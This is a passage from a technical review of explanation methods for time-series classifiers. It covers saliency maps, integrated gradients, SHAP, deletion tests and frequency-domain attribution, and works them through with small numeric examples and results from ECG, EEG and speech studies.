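A synthetic signal can show more clearly than a collection of recordings which pattern excites a unit. In recordings, that pattern may always occur together with something else. *Zoom In* (Olah, Cammarata and colleagues, 2020) points out that everything in an optimised input is there because it made the unit fire more. Penalties weaken this argument a little, because they also shape the signal.

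Olah and colleagues used seven separate arguments to argue that certain units in InceptionV1 detect curves, and only one relied on optimised images. The main reason for needing other evidence is that an optimised image may not show everything a unit responds to. Another unit in InceptionV1 responds to cat faces, the fronts of cars and cat legs. A single search finds one maximum, which might be any of these. Repeating the search from different starting points can reveal the others, provided that the analyst looks at each result separately. An average over many runs, like the one Safarzadeh and colleagues plotted for the last layer, could blend two preferred signals into a shape that excites the unit less than either.

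Real recordings can reveal what synthetic signals miss. Truong and colleagues looked for the samples that gave their network's highest class scores, and found that some were not plausible brain activity. The top sample for the female class contained large, slow drifts, probably from eye movements. The spectra of the synthetic signals had given no sign of this.

Synthesising a hidden unit's preferred signal does not show whether the network uses that unit, because the search ignores every later layer. Synthesising a signal for a class score tests the output directly, but it still shows only what would raise the score, which may not be what raises it on real data. For the EEG classifier, a direct test would be to remove the 7 to 8 Hz rhythm from real recordings of men and count how many predictions change.

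## Saliency maps on real signals and how far the methods agree

A saliency map scores each sample of a recorded signal by how much it mattered to one prediction, whereas activation maximisation constructs a signal that would excite a unit or raise a class score. Some saliency methods measure how the output would respond to a small change in the sample, others how it would respond to the sample's removal, and others how much of the output can be credited to the sample. The spike filter [-1, 2, -1] is simple enough to calculate all three by hand. Below, *F*(*x*) is the filter's average output after the ReLU, which is 4/6 for the signal [0, 0, 1, 3, 1, 0, 0, 0].

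### Gradient methods

The plain gradient, ∂*F*/∂*xₜ*, is the change in the output per unit of change in sample *t*. The filter's output is positive at only one of its six positions, the one over 1, 3, 1, and the ReLU sets the rest to zero. The gradient is therefore the filter's weights at that position, divided by six: [0, 0, -1, 2, -1, 0, 0, 0]/6. Raising the peak by 0.1 raises the average by 0.033, and raising either neighbour by 0.1 lowers it by 0.017.

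Plain gradients are often noisy, and a small change to the example shows one reason. Suppose interference raises the seventh sample from 0 to 0.01. The filter centred there now gives 0.02 instead of 0, so the ReLU passes it on, and the gradient at the last three samples changes from zero to [-1, 2, -1]/6. The map now marks this almost flat stretch as strongly as the spike, although the output has changed by only 0.003. A variant called SmoothGrad averages the gradients of many copies of the recording, each with different random noise added. Another variant, guided backpropagation, discards negative values as the gradient passes back through each ReLU.

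Gradient times input multiplies each gradient by the sample's value, *xₜ* ∂*F*/∂*xₜ*. For the spike, this gives [0, 0, -1, 6, -1, 0, 0, 0]/6. The interference at the end of the signal would now score only 0.02/6. The scores for the spike add up to 4/6, which is the whole output, so each score is a share of it. In most networks the scores don't add up to the output, because biases and other operations make it more than a sum of scaled inputs.

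Integrated gradients restore the sum. The analyst chooses a baseline *x*′, a reference signal that stands for the absence of anything relevant, and moves in a straight line from the baseline to the recording:

IG*ₜ* = (*xₜ* − *x*′*ₜ*) ∫₀¹ ∂*F*(*x*′ + α(*x* − *x*′))/∂*xₜ* dα

*Shift-Invariant Feature Attribution in the Application of Wireless Electrocardiograms* (Getnet, Tasissa and Dargie, 2026) derives the formula from the chain rule, by which the rate at which the output changes along the line is the dot product of the gradient and *x* − *x*′. Integrating this rate from α = 0 to α = 1 gives the total change, *F*(*x*) − *F*(*x*′). Because the dot product is a sum over samples, the total splits into one term for each sample, which is that sample's score. In practice, a program approximates the integral with an average over a few dozen points on the line.

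With a baseline of zeros, the line from the baseline to the spike passes through smaller copies of the spike. The same filter position is active in all of them, so the gradient is constant and integrated gradients give [0, 0, -1, 6, -1, 0, 0, 0]/6 again. In a deep network, different units switch on and off along this line, and the two methods usually disagree.

### Tracing the output back through the layers

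Layer-wise relevance propagation, or LRP, starts with the output and divides it among the values in the layer below in proportion to what each contributed, then repeats this down to the input. In its common ε form, the relevance of value *j* is

*Rⱼ* = Σₖ *Rₖ* *aⱼwⱼₖ* / (Σᵢ *aᵢwᵢₖ* + ε)

where *aⱼ* is the value itself, *wⱼₖ* is its weight in unit *k* of the layer above, and ε is a small number that prevents division by zero. In the spike example, the three samples contribute −1, 6 and −1 to a filter output of 4. They therefore receive −1/4, 6/4 and −1/4 of the average, 4/6, which is the same map as before.

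A class activation map stops at the last convolutional layer. It adds up that layer's feature maps *Aₖ*, weighted by the class weights *wₖ* that the network applies after pooling:

CAM(*t*) = Σₖ *wₖAₖ*(*t*)

The weight for the class "spike" is 3, so the map is [0, 0, 12, 0, 0, 0]. Its mean is 2, and adding the bias of −1 gives the class score of 1. The map shows where the filter responded but not which of the three samples it covered caused the response. In a deeper network, one value in the map may depend on hundreds of samples.

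Mekonnen notes in *Explaining Time Series Classifiers Through Post-Hoc XAI Methods Capturing Temporal Dependencies* that class activation maps require a network that ends in global average pooling. Grad-CAM removes this restriction by replacing each class weight with the average gradient of the class score with respect to the feature map. It then applies a ReLU to the weighted sum to keep only evidence for the class. Guided Grad-CAM multiplies the result by a guided-backpropagation map to recover detail at the level of single samples.

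### Removing samples

Occlusion replaces one sample, or a short window, with a neutral value and scores it by how far the output falls. Replacing the peak of the spike with 0 leaves the average unchanged, as in the earlier erasure example, so the peak scores 0. Replacing either neighbour with 0 makes the spike sharper and raises the average to 5/6, so each neighbour scores −1/6.

The Shapley value comes from game theory, where it divides a payout among players who cooperate. Here, the players are samples or segments, and *v*(*S*) is the output when the network receives only the set *S*, with everything else replaced. The score of player *i* is its average effect over all the sets it could join:

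φᵢ = Σ*S* |*S*|! (*n* − |*S*| − 1)!/*n*! × [*v*(*S* with *i*) − *v*(*S*)]

where *n* is the number of players and the sum runs over all sets without *i*. The explanation method known as SHAP estimates these values. For the spike, with zeros as replacements, the peak's effect is 6/6 when it joins an empty signal, 3/6 when one neighbour is present and 0 when both are. The weighted average is 3/6. Each neighbour gets 0.5/6.

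| Method (scores in sixths) | Left neighbour | Peak | Right neighbour | Sum |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Plain gradient | −1 | 2 | −1 | 0 |
| Gradient times input, integrated gradients, LRP | −1 | 6 | −1 | 4 |
| Occlusion of single samples | −1 | 0 | −1 | −2 |
| Shapley values | 0.5 | 3 | 0.5 | 4 |

All four maps are calculated correctly, yet they disagree about whether the peak mattered and whether its neighbours helped or hurt. The neighbours get a positive Shapley value because the peak is missing from some of the sets, and there a neighbour's 1 on its own counts as a spike. So when two methods disagree about an ECG, that doesn't show that either is wrong about the network.

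Such disagreements are common. *Improving the Evaluation and Actionability of Explanation Methods for Multivariate Time Series* (Serramazza, Le Nguyen and Ifrim, 2024) shows heat maps from two methods for the same repetition of a weightlifting exercise, recorded as the heights of eight points on the body. The maps highlight very different parts of the movement.

### Position without shape

The spike filter shows why a high score does not identify the property that matters. For a step input, [0, 0, 0, 3, 3, 3, 3, 3], gradient times input gives [0, 0, 0, 6, -3, 0, 0, 0]/6. The highest score is 6/6 at the fourth sample, the same as for the spike. Maps often show high scores in a bright colour and the rest in dull ones, so the step and the spike would look much the same on such a map.

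On an ECG, a bright patch over an R peak could come from a network that measures the height of the peak, the width of the QRS complex, or the interval since the previous beat. Saliency maps for regular and irregular rhythms could both highlight every R peak. To tell which property the network uses, an analyst would have to change one while keeping the others fixed, for example by moving a beat without altering its shape.

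### What counts as neutral

Integrated gradients, occlusion and SHAP all need a signal that stands for "nothing here". For photographs, analysts often use black. In a time series, zero may be an ordinary value, an impossible one or, in standardised data, the average.

The choice of baseline matters most when the evidence is a feature missing from the signal. A missing P-wave, for example, leaves a flat stretch close to zero. With a baseline of zeros, *xₜ* − *x*′*ₜ* is close to zero there, so integrated gradients give the stretch almost no score even if the network's diagnosis depends on it. If the baseline is a normal heartbeat, the difference over that stretch is a whole P-wave, and the score can be large.

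Even a constant offset changes the map. Adding 1 to every sample of the spike signal doesn't change the filter's output, because the filter's weights sum to zero. But gradient times input at the spike becomes [-2, 8, -2]/6 instead of [-1, 6, -1]/6, and integrated gradients from a zero baseline change in the same way. A viewer comparing the maps would think that the neighbours count twice as much in one signal as in the other, even though the network's output is the same for both.

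Getnet and colleagues argue that a zero baseline makes no sense for ECGs because no state of the heart produces a zero signal, and that cardiologists already compare a trace with a normal or resting one. As the baseline, they use a recording of the same person sitting still. This creates a new problem because the two recordings can start at different points in the heartbeat.

A small misalignment between the baseline and the recording can distort the spike filter's map. If the resting baseline is a lower spike, [0, 0, 1, 2, 1, 0, 0, 0], the recording differs from it only at the peak, and integrated gradients give [0, 0, 0, 2, 0, 0, 0, 0]/6. If the baseline's spike comes one sample later, the map becomes [0, 0, -1, 2.67, -0.33, 0.67, 0, 0]/6. Both maps add up to the difference in output, 2/6, but the second gives a positive score to the sixth sample, where the recording is flat.

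To prevent this, Getnet and colleagues slide the resting ECG by up to one heartbeat, wrapping it round at the end, and keep the shift at which its dot product with the recording has the largest absolute value. In the example, the dot product is 8 when the two spikes coincide and 5 when they are one sample apart, so they would keep the aligned baseline. The resulting map no longer depends on where in the heartbeat the baseline starts, which is what they mean by shift-invariant.

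Getnet and colleagues tested the method on 54 people who wore a wireless ECG while they sat, stood, walked, climbed stairs, descended stairs, skipped and ran. A residual network, which is a convolutional network with shortcut connections between layers, identified the activity from three leads with 98.5% accuracy. To make the maps readable, the researchers divided each interval between R peaks into four equal parts, roughly the ST segment, the T-wave, the P-wave and the PQ segment, and added up the scores in each. The T-wave and P-wave parts almost always scored higher than the other two, which contain the QRS complex. The researchers conclude that these waves contributed most to the recognition, and find this plausible because exertion changes them more than it changes the QRS complex.

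The choice of baseline may account for much of this result. The QRS complex is the tallest part of the trace, so the best shift will usually lay one QRS complex over another. The difference between recording and baseline is then small there, and integrated gradients multiply by that difference, so the QRS complex could get a low score even if the network would fail without it. The maps show which departures from rest raised the score, but not every part of the heartbeat the network uses. A shift also cannot correct for heart rate. When a runner's heart beats twice as fast as at rest, at most every other beat lines up with the baseline, and some of the scores on the T- and P-waves may reflect timing rather than shape.

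### Neighbouring samples and segments

Successive samples in a recording are rarely independent. In an ECG recorded at 500 samples a second, a T-wave spans dozens of samples, each close in value to the next. Replacing a single sample creates a tiny spike that a real heartbeat would not produce, and any unit that responds to sharp changes will react to the spike itself. LIME feeds the network many randomly altered copies of the recording and fits a linear model to its outputs, giving more weight to copies close to the original. Mekonnen criticises both LIME and SHAP for treating time steps or segments as independent features.

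Grouping samples into segments makes the changes less artificial. It also reduces the computation needed for exact SHAP values, because eight samples form 256 possible sets and 500 samples form more than 10¹⁵⁰, while ten segments form only 1,024. SHAP programs usually estimate the values from a selection of sets, however. The segment boundaries also affect the map. If an analyst divides the spike signal into pairs of samples, the left neighbour shares a segment with the peak and the right neighbour shares one with a zero. The Shapley values of these segments are 3.5/6 and 0.5/6. Dividing each value equally between the segment's two samples gives the left neighbour 1.75/6 and the right one 0.25/6, although the spike is symmetrical and the two neighbours have identical roles.

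*ShapeX* (2025) tries to place segment boundaries at meaningful points in the signal. It first learns a set of typical shapes, then finds the stretches of a recording that match them and calculates Shapley values for those stretches. This avoids cutting a wave in half, but the method can only assign importance to patterns it learned in the first step.

Elaborate segmentation may bring little benefit. *An Empirical Evaluation of Factors Affecting SHAP Explanation of Time Series Classification* (Papadeas, Serramazza and colleagues, 2025) compared eight ways of dividing a series, using four classifiers and five datasets that ranged from hand gestures to the brightness of stars. Equal segments did as well as or better than most of the alternatives, and the number of segments mattered more than the method of choosing their boundaries. The classifiers were of varied kinds, but only one of the four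 was a neural network trained from end to end, so the study gives limited evidence about such networks.

The same study found that many programs wrongly copy a segment's Shapley value to every sample in it. In the example above, this would make the scores sum to 8/6, twice the output, and would favor long segments over short ones. Dividing each value by the segment's length corrects the sum. This improved the evaluation scores in most cases, especially when segments varied widely in length, and made practically no difference when the segments were equally long.

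### Deletion tests

Without knowing what the network really uses, an analyst can still check whether a map behaves as a faithful one should. The most common check, the erasure test, deletes samples in order of their scores. In the version that Baer, Grau and colleagues (2025), in *Why Do Class-Dependent Evaluation Effects Occur with Time Series Feature Attributions?*, use, the analyst makes two series of altered recordings, one that replaces the highest-scoring samples first and one that starts with the lowest. The degradation score is the average gap between the network's probability for the class in the two series:

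DS = (1/*m*) Σᵢ (*p*ᵢ, lowest first − *p*ᵢ, highest first)

where *m* is the number of steps. A good map should produce a large positive score, because the prediction collapses quickly in one series and holds up in the other. Another version also works in reverse. It starts from an average member of a different class, inserts the recording's highest-scoring samples first and measures how quickly the prediction recovers.

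The main weakness is that deletion creates signals unlike any in the training data. If the probability falls, the deletion may have removed evidence the network used, or the network may be reacting to the flat stretches and jumps that the test introduced. When Papadeas and colleagues replaced more and more of a set of hand-movement recordings with other values, one classifier's accuracy fell slightly and then rose again. The test depends on performance getting steadily worse as more values are replaced, so the score meant little in this case.

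Adding similar noise during training makes the altered signals more like the training data, but it produces a different network from the one the analyst set out to explain. Papadeas and colleagues did not add this noise because, in preliminary tests, it had reduced the accuracy of classifiers other than neural networks.

The replacement value in a deletion test can also determine which map scores better. Papadeas and colleagues made SHAP maps with two backgrounds, one of zeros and one of the training data's average at each time step, and ran deletion tests with several kinds of replacement. For a residual network that classified stars, the zero background scored better when the replacement was the overall mean, and the average background scored better when it was the mean at each time step. The second result is close to circular, because the test removes samples in almost the same way as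 SHAP did to make the map. If the data were standardised, the overall mean would be near zero and the first result would be circular too.

Deletion also works better as a test for some classes than for others. In the worked example, a perfectly flat signal belongs to the class "no spike". Replacing any of its samples with zero changes nothing, so every map of it gets a degradation score of 0. *Class-Dependent Perturbation Effects in Evaluating Time Series Attributions* (2025) tested five attribution methods on four datasets and found substantial differences between classes. The replacement strategies with the best average results often had the largest differences. An average over all recordings can therefore hide a class for which the test hardly works.

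Baer and colleagues then planted patterns in artificial series, so they knew where the distinguishing part was. Degradation scores correlated only weakly with how well the maps located it, and the two measures often differed on which class had the better maps. This weakens the case for using deletion to judge whether a map is correct, although a network may well rely on only part of a planted pattern.

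### Randomised weights and small changes

A second check replaces the network's trained weights with random ones and calculates the map again. If the map hardly changes, it reflects the recording or the network's layout, not anything the network learned. Methods that multiply by the input are especially likely to fail this check, because a tall peak in the signal tends to dominate the map whatever the weights are. Suppose the spike filter's weights change to [1, 1, 1], which smooths the signal instead of picking out sharp points. Gradient times input then gives [0, 0, 3, 9, 3, 0, 0, 0]/6, which is still largest at the peak. The cosine similarity between the old and new maps is 0.78, where 1 means identical patterns and 0 means unrelated ones.

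Passing this check is weak evidence, because it shows that the map depends on the weights but not that it depends on them in the right way. Maps of random numbers pass easily, since no two are alike.

The third check adds slight noise to the recording and measures the largest change in the map. An unstable map is hard to rely on because two recordings of the same patient are never identical. But a blank map is perfectly stable, and a faithful map has to change if the noise causes the network to rely on different samples. The map's stability is therefore informative only when compared with the network's.

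### Nine methods on six datasets

Löffler, Lai and colleagues (2025), in *Don’t get me wrong*, applied these checks and two others to nine methods: plain gradient, integrated gradients, SmoothGrad, guided backpropagation, Grad-CAM, Guided Grad-CAM, LRP, LIME and SHAP. They used six public datasets, including engine noise, pedestrian counts, household electricity use and body movements. The first additional check was whether the maps for the most likely and least likely classes differed, as they should if a map explains a particular class. The second was whether maps of different recordings from the same class resembled each other after being aligned by stretching and compressing time.

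No method did best on all five measures. Grad-CAM and Guided Grad-CAM scored above average when the researchers deleted the highest-scoring samples wherever they lay, but comparatively low when they deleted whole sequences. Grad-CAM also distinguished best between classes. Guided Grad-CAM, guided backpropagation and LRP often produced similar maps before and after the researchers randomised the network's weights. Plain gradients, integrated gradients, LIME and SHAP passed that check, but integrated gradients scored below average on deletion and barely distinguished between classes, and plain gradients and LIME were sensitive to noise.

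With an ε as small as the one Löffler and colleagues chose, LRP in a network with ReLUs is close to gradient times input. The outline of the recording may therefore appear in the LRP map whatever the weights are. This can't fully explain the LRP result, because integrated gradients from a zero baseline also multiply by the input, and they passed.

On one set of engine recordings, random saliency maps passed the weight-randomisation check and reached a deletion score of 0.57. Löffler and colleagues considered that score relatively high and took this as a sign that even the better methods' scores on that dataset were not entirely reliable. A deletion score therefore needs a random map's score for comparison.

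The dataset affected the scores much more than the choice between two types of convolutional network did. Maps also scored better on deletion for networks trained with dropout, which switches off random units during training, than for networks trained with penalties on large weights, even where the networks' accuracies were within a percentage point of each other. Dropout encourages a network to rely on many features, so the deletion score depends on how the network spreads its reliance across features as well as on the quality of the map. Comparing the scores of maps from different networks can therefore be misleading.

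Löffler and colleagues recommend testing saliency methods with deletion and weight randomisation first, discarding any that fail either test, and only then checking how stable the remaining methods are and how well their maps match labelled segments. This order is sensible because a map can look plausible without being faithful to the network.

### The same signal in a different place

If a network recognises a pattern wherever it occurs, its saliency map should move with the pattern. Balestra, Li and Müller (2023), in *On the Consistency and Robustness of Saliency Explanations for Time Series Classification*, tested this on five single-channel datasets, including ECGs and electricity demand records. They placed each recording at the beginning, middle or end of one channel in a four-channel frame five-thirds as long as the recording, and filled the rest of the frame with random noise. They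 trained networks on all three versions and compared how the maps ranked the time points within the recording.

A second test swapped the channel containing the recording with a noise channel. Both tests compared rankings using Kendall's τ, which is 1 when two rankings are identical and about 0 when they are unrelated. The ranges below cover five datasets and three methods: integrated gradients, ablation (a form of occlusion), and permutation, which removes information by shuffling values between recordings.

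| Network | Recording moved in time | Channels exchanged |
|---|---|---|
| LSTM (a recurrent network) | 0.48 to 0.95 | 0.45 to 0.97 |
| Temporal convolutional network | −0.03 to 0.48 | 0.07 to 0.68 |
| Transformer | −0.11 to 0.32 | 0.04 to 0.54 |

For convolutional networks and transformers, moving a recording often produced an almost unrelated ranking of the same samples. The LSTM's maps were the most consistent but among the least informative, because Balestra and colleagues found that importance was concentrated on the last time steps. On the electricity-demand data, permutation reached a τ of 0.94 with the LSTM, but the top-ranked values included only 4% of the recording in one position and none of it in the other two. Chance alone would give about 15%, the recording's share of the frame.

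The low values for the other networks are harder to interpret. A network can label a recording correctly in all three positions while relying on different samples each time, especially if noise surrounds the recording and the network has learned to use absolute position. A faithful map would then be inconsistent. In the second test, Balestra and colleagues trained separate networks on the original and swapped channels, so some of the disagreement may come from differences between training runs. The tests show that a ranking of samples from one window should not be applied to the next, but they don't show whether the method or the network is responsible.

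### Whether removal methods are better

Serramazza and colleagues reached a more definite conclusion than Löffler and colleagues. Across several datasets and classifiers, they found that SHAP and ablation did better than gradient-based methods, and that dividing each channel into 5 to 20 equal segments improved the maps and saved time. In Löffler and colleagues' detailed example of engine recordings, however, SHAP did poorly on deletion.

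Differences in set-up could explain the conflict. Löffler and colleagues used 50 segments and a version of SHAP that estimates all the values at once by regression, while Serramazza and colleagues used far fewer segments and sampled the effect of adding each one. Estimates get less certain as the number of segments grows. Deletion tests on real data also favour removal methods such as SHAP and ablation to some degree, because these methods calculate the effect of replacing parts of the signal, and the test measures how accurately a method predicts that effect.

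Serramazza and colleagues also used the maps to rank the channels of each dataset by importance, then trained classifiers on only the highest-ranked channels. This reduced the data considerably and improved accuracy. The result is evidence that the maps can find channels with useful information, and it doesn't depend on showing a trained network unnatural signals. But the new classifiers could use the remaining channels differently from the original network, so their accuracy doesn't establish which samples that network relied on.

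## Explanations in the frequency domain

A saliency map over time can locate a network's evidence only if the evidence is confined to particular times, and the evidence for a rhythm is spread over every cycle. For example, take the signal [1, 0, -1, 0, 1, 0, -1, 0], a wave with a period of four samples, and a linear filter with the same eight numbers as weights. Multiplying each sample by its weight gives the saliency map [1, 0, 1, 0, 1, 0, 1, 0], which sums to the filter's score of 4. The map marks every other sample equally but doesn't show that the filter responds to a wave with a period of four samples.

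A quite different detector can produce the same map. If the signal and the filter are both [1, 0, 1, 0, 1, 0, 1, 0], the score is again 4 and the contributions are again 1, 0, 1, 0, 1, 0, 1, 0. To separate the two filters, an analyst can use the discrete Fourier transform, which rewrites a signal as a sum of waves with a whole number of cycles. Crediting the score to waves instead of samples gives:

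| Cycles in eight samples | 0 | 1 | 2 | 3 | 4 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Signal and filter 1, 0, −1, 0, … | 0 | 0 | 4 | 0 | 0 |
| Signal and filter 1, 0, 1, 0, … | 2 | 0 | 0 | 0 | 2 |

The first filter's whole score comes from one frequency. The second's comes half from the signal's constant level and half from the fastest wave that eight samples can represent.

### Virtual inspection layers

Most networks take raw samples as input, so the analyst needs a way to credit waves without retraining the network on spectra. Vielhaben, Lapuschkin and colleagues (2023), in *Explainable AI for Time Series via Virtual Inspection Layers*, do it in four steps:

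1. Transform the recording into coefficients, each with an amplitude *rₖ* and a phase φ*ₖ*, which fixes where the wave's peaks fall.
2. Put the inverse transform in front of the network's first layer. It turns the coefficients back into the original samples, so the prediction stays the same.
3. Calculate the relevance *Rₙ* of each sample *xₙ* as usual, for example by layer-wise relevance propagation.
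4. Go one layer further back and divide each sample's relevance among the waves, in proportion to what each wave adds to that sample.

Wave *k* adds (*rₖ*/√*N*) cos(2π*kn*/*N* + φ*ₖ*) to sample *n* of a signal with *N* samples, so its relevance is

*Rₖ* = (*rₖ*/√*N*) Σₙ cos(2π*kn*/*N* + φ*ₖ*) *Rₙ*/*xₙ*

In the example, *Rₙ*/*xₙ* equals the filter's weights, if 0/0 counts as 0. The wave with two cycles has amplitude √2 and phase 0, and the sum over *n* is 4, so *R*₂ = (√2/√8) × 4 = 2. The transform of a real signal lists each frequency between the lowest and the highest twice, here as *k* = 2 and *k* = 6. The entry at *k* = 6 also receives 2, so the wave's relevance is 4 in total. The total relevance of the waves always equals that of the samples, because the waves add up to the signal.

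Using the frequency domain also avoids a problem with the spike filter's time map, which a constant offset distorted without affecting the filter's output. The offset changes only the zero-frequency coefficient, which has no relevance because the filter's weights sum to zero, so the frequency map stays the same.

For signals whose frequency content changes over time, Vielhaben and colleagues cut the recording into windows and transform each one to map time against frequency. The inspection layer also works with gradient times input or integrated gradients. DFT-LRP, the version that uses relevance propagation, is the only method that *Software Frameworks for Explainable AI in Time Series Classification* (2026), a review of available packages, lists as able to explain a time-series input by frequency. *CENDRe* (Holzapfel, Posada Moreno and Trimpe, 2026) uses inspection layers to locate concepts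 in time or frequency.

### What the time maps missed

Vielhaben and colleagues compared time and frequency relevance maps in four cases. In the first, they built signals of 2,560 samples from many waves plus noise. Each signal was labelled with which of four frequencies (5, 16, 32 and 53 cycles per signal) it contained, and a small network predicted more than 99% of the labels correctly. The time map spread relevance almost evenly over the signal. In the frequency map, 94% of the positive relevance fell on the labelled frequencies, or 80% for a network trained with much stronger noise. This score omits the evidence from absent frequencies. A signal is labelled "5 and 16" partly because 32 and 53 are absent, but the formula gives zero relevance to any wave with zero amplitude.

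The second case was a network that identified a speaker's sex from the raw waveform of a spoken digit, with 92% accuracy. Its time map highlighted the loud part of the recording, and its frequency map highlighted the pitch of the voice and multiples of that pitch. The most relevant bands were 99–156, 276–307 and 425–438 Hz for men, and 182–255 and 392–487 Hz for women. A second network of the same design, trained on spectra, relied mostly on the pitch itself. The average correlation between the two networks' frequency maps was only 0.43, so the networks had learned different detectors for the same task.

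For the third case, Vielhaben and colleagues added noise to every spoken "zero" in the training data. The resulting network labelled 98% of noisy recordings "zero", whatever the digit. Here the time map was of some help, because it showed relevance in the silence before and after the word. The frequency map was more specific and placed the relevance below 50 Hz, where the noise was.

The fourth case involved a fault that nobody had planted. A network sorted single heartbeats from a public ECG database into five categories with 95.3% accuracy. For a normal beat, the time map highlighted the QRS complex, as a cardiologist would hope. In the frequency map, much of the relevance lay at zero frequency, which is the mean of the trace. The mean was the most relevant component in 44.3% of the test beats. Vielhaben and colleagues conclude that the network relies on a shortcut. That is likely but not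 certain, because they padded each beat to 1.5 seconds, so the mean may depend on the length of the beat and the width of its waves. Subtracting the mean from every beat and counting how many predicted labels change would show how much the network relies on it.

The time map missed the pattern in three of the four cases and gave only a hint of it in the other. The researchers chose cases in which they expected frequency to matter, so these results don't show how often time maps fail in general. The frequency maps were also no more faithful by the usual test, which deletes the most relevant features first. For the network that recognised the spoken digits, the area under the probability curve was 0.28 in both time and frequency. The frequency map was more concentrated, with an entropy of 6.00 against 6.69. Both maps divide up the same output, and the advantage of the frequency map is that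 a person can read it more easily.

### Masking frequencies

An analyst without access to the network's gradients can remove frequencies and watch the prediction. Mujkanovic, Doskoč and colleagues (2020), in *timeXplain*, adapted SHAP to score frequencies in this way. Brüsch, Wickstrøm and colleagues (2024), in *FreqRISE*, use random masks instead. They transform the recording, set about half the coefficients to zero, transform back and record the class probability. After *M* such masks, the relevance of frequency *k* is

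*Rₖ* = (1/(*M p*)) Σₘ *y*ₘ *m*ₘ(*k*)

where *y*ₘ is the output under mask *m*, *m*ₘ(*k*) is 1 if the mask keeps the frequency and 0 if not, and *p* is the chance of keeping it. In effect, this is the average output over the masks that keep *k*.

For the eight-sample wave, masks that keep the two-cycle frequency always give a score of 4. Masks that keep any other frequency are equally likely to give 4 or 0, so each irrelevant frequency gets a relevance of 2. The method itself produces this background relevance, which Brüsch and colleagues remove by setting low values to zero. They needed 10,000 masks per recording for the speech data.

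They repeated the four-frequency test with a slightly deeper network and checked whether the top-ranked frequencies were the planted ones. With little noise in the training data, all methods scored at least 99%. With strong noise, FreqRISE stayed at 100%, while relevance propagation fell to 63.8% and integrated gradients to 52.4%. The results on spoken digits were less clear. The table gives the area under the deletion curve, where lower is better. The time-domain result in the last row is for RISE, the image method from which FreqRISE derives.

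| | Digit, time | Digit, frequency | Digit, both | Sex, time | Sex, frequency | Sex, both |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Integrated gradients | 0.121 | 0.150 | 0.127 | 0.250 | 0.232 | 0.212 |
| Relevance propagation | 0.144 | 0.128 | 0.134 | 0.231 | 0.235 | 0.228 |
| RISE or FreqRISE | 0.207 | 0.119 | 0.076 | 0.266 | 0.226 | 0.230 |

FreqRISE did best on spoken digits with a time-frequency map, which makes sense because a spoken digit is a sequence of sounds. For classifying the speaker's sex, it did slightly better with frequency alone. Integrated gradients, however, did best on digits in the time domain, so the best domain depends on the method even for the same task.

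Setting single coefficients to zero can create artefacts. A one-second recording has coefficients only at whole numbers of hertz, so a 12.5 Hz rhythm leaks into many of them and no single deletion removes it. *FLEXtime* (Brüsch, Wickstrøm and colleagues, 2024) therefore splits the signal with a bank of band-pass filters and learns a weight between 0 and 1 for each band, keeping the prediction close to the original while reducing the total weight. With only the most important 10% of the frequency content kept, the average probability of the correct spoken digit was 0.907, against 0.858 with FreqRISE and 0.604 with integrated gradients. In one recording of a "six", only FLEXtime highlighted high frequencies, and the network still classified the recording as "six" when given that high band alone.

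Their results also show that this test can mean little on some data. On ECGs, keeping a random 10% of the frequencies gave a probability of 0.811 for the correct class, compared with only 0.715 for frequencies selected by integrated gradients.

Chung, Jo and colleagues (2024) mask cells of the time-frequency map in *Time is Not Enough*. Their framework, SpectralX, can use existing methods such as LIME and SHAP or the team's own method, which selects one cell per round. In each round, that method tries 2,000 random masks, averages each cell's effect on the class probability and picks the most influential cell. The best-performing version combines the effect of deleting a cell from the recording with a smaller weight on the effect of inserting it into a neutral background.

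One dataset was designed so that time maps could not separate two of its classes. One class had a slow wave in the first 16 samples and a fast wave in the last 16, and the other had the reverse, so the same stretches of time were important in both. Time-frequency cells can separate the two classes, but the methods only partly recovered the planted cells. The combined version had the highest areas under the precision and recall curves, 0.55 and 0.49 out of a possible 1.

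On nine public datasets, Chung and colleagues compared how far the class probability dropped after removing the most important stretch of time and after removing the most important cell. This comparison comes closest to measuring how often frequency helps. With the combined version, removing the cell caused the larger drop on eight of the nine datasets, but the average drops were 0.154 for the cell and 0.147 for the stretch, a small difference compared with the variation between classifiers. With KernelSHAP, an approximation of SHAP, removing the stretch caused the larger average drop, 0.131 against 0.128. Chung and colleagues point out that removing a cell deletes less than removing a stretch, so a near tie favours the cell. A near tie does not show that a time map would have missed the pattern.

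### Cross-domain integrated gradients

Kechris, Dan and Atienza (2025), in *Time series saliency maps*, extend integrated gradients to any transform *T* that is differentiable and has a differentiable inverse. Instead of moving in a straight line from the baseline to the recording, the method moves from the transformed baseline *z*′ to the transformed recording *z*, and converts each point on the way back into a signal for the network *F*:

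IG*ᵢ* = 2 ∫₀¹ Re[(*zᵢ* − *z*′*ᵢ*) ∂*F*(*T*⁻¹(*z*′ + α(*z* − *z*′)))/∂*zᵢ*] dα

Because Fourier coefficients are complex numbers, the formula uses the factor 2 and the real part Re to combine the effects of each coefficient's real and imaginary parts. The scores therefore still add up to the difference in output between the recording and the baseline. For real-valued transforms, the formula reduces to ordinary integrated gradients. With the Fourier transform, it gives the same map as ordinary integrated gradients with an inspection layer, and its main advantage is that it also allows other transforms.

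Kechris and colleagues checked the method on a network they built by hand. One filter passed frequencies below 2.5 Hz and the other passed those above, each followed by a ReLU and averaging. For a wave of amplitude *a* that a filter multiplies by *b*, the output is *ab*/π, regardless of where its peaks fall. The time map showed periodic stripes, while the frequency map attributed the entire output to the wave's own frequency, 1 Hz for one class and 4 Hz for the other, which matches how the network works.

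They then examined a trained network that estimates heart rate from a light sensor on the wrist. This is a regression task, but the problem is the same because the pulse and the wearer's movements overlap in time and separate in frequency. Deleting the 3% of frequencies ranked most important changed the estimate by 66 beats per minute on average, compared with 10 for the top 3% of time points and 9 for random frequencies. The gap between frequency and time is partly an effect of the test, because removing one frequency alters the whole window, while a network can often bridge a few missing samples. This doesn't explain why the top-ranked frequencies mattered more than random ones, since removing either alters the whole window. In one recording where the network was wrong by 27 beats per minute, the map showed that it had relied on frequencies unrelated to the heart.

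To explain a seizure detector, researchers used independent component analysis, which separates the mixed signals from the EEG electrodes into presumed sources. In one recording, the source with the most epileptic activity got the highest importance score, and the sources with muscle activity got almost none. Across the test recordings, deleting the top source changed the detector's predicted seizure probability by 0.18, compared with 0.01 for deleting a random source.

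### Choosing the domain

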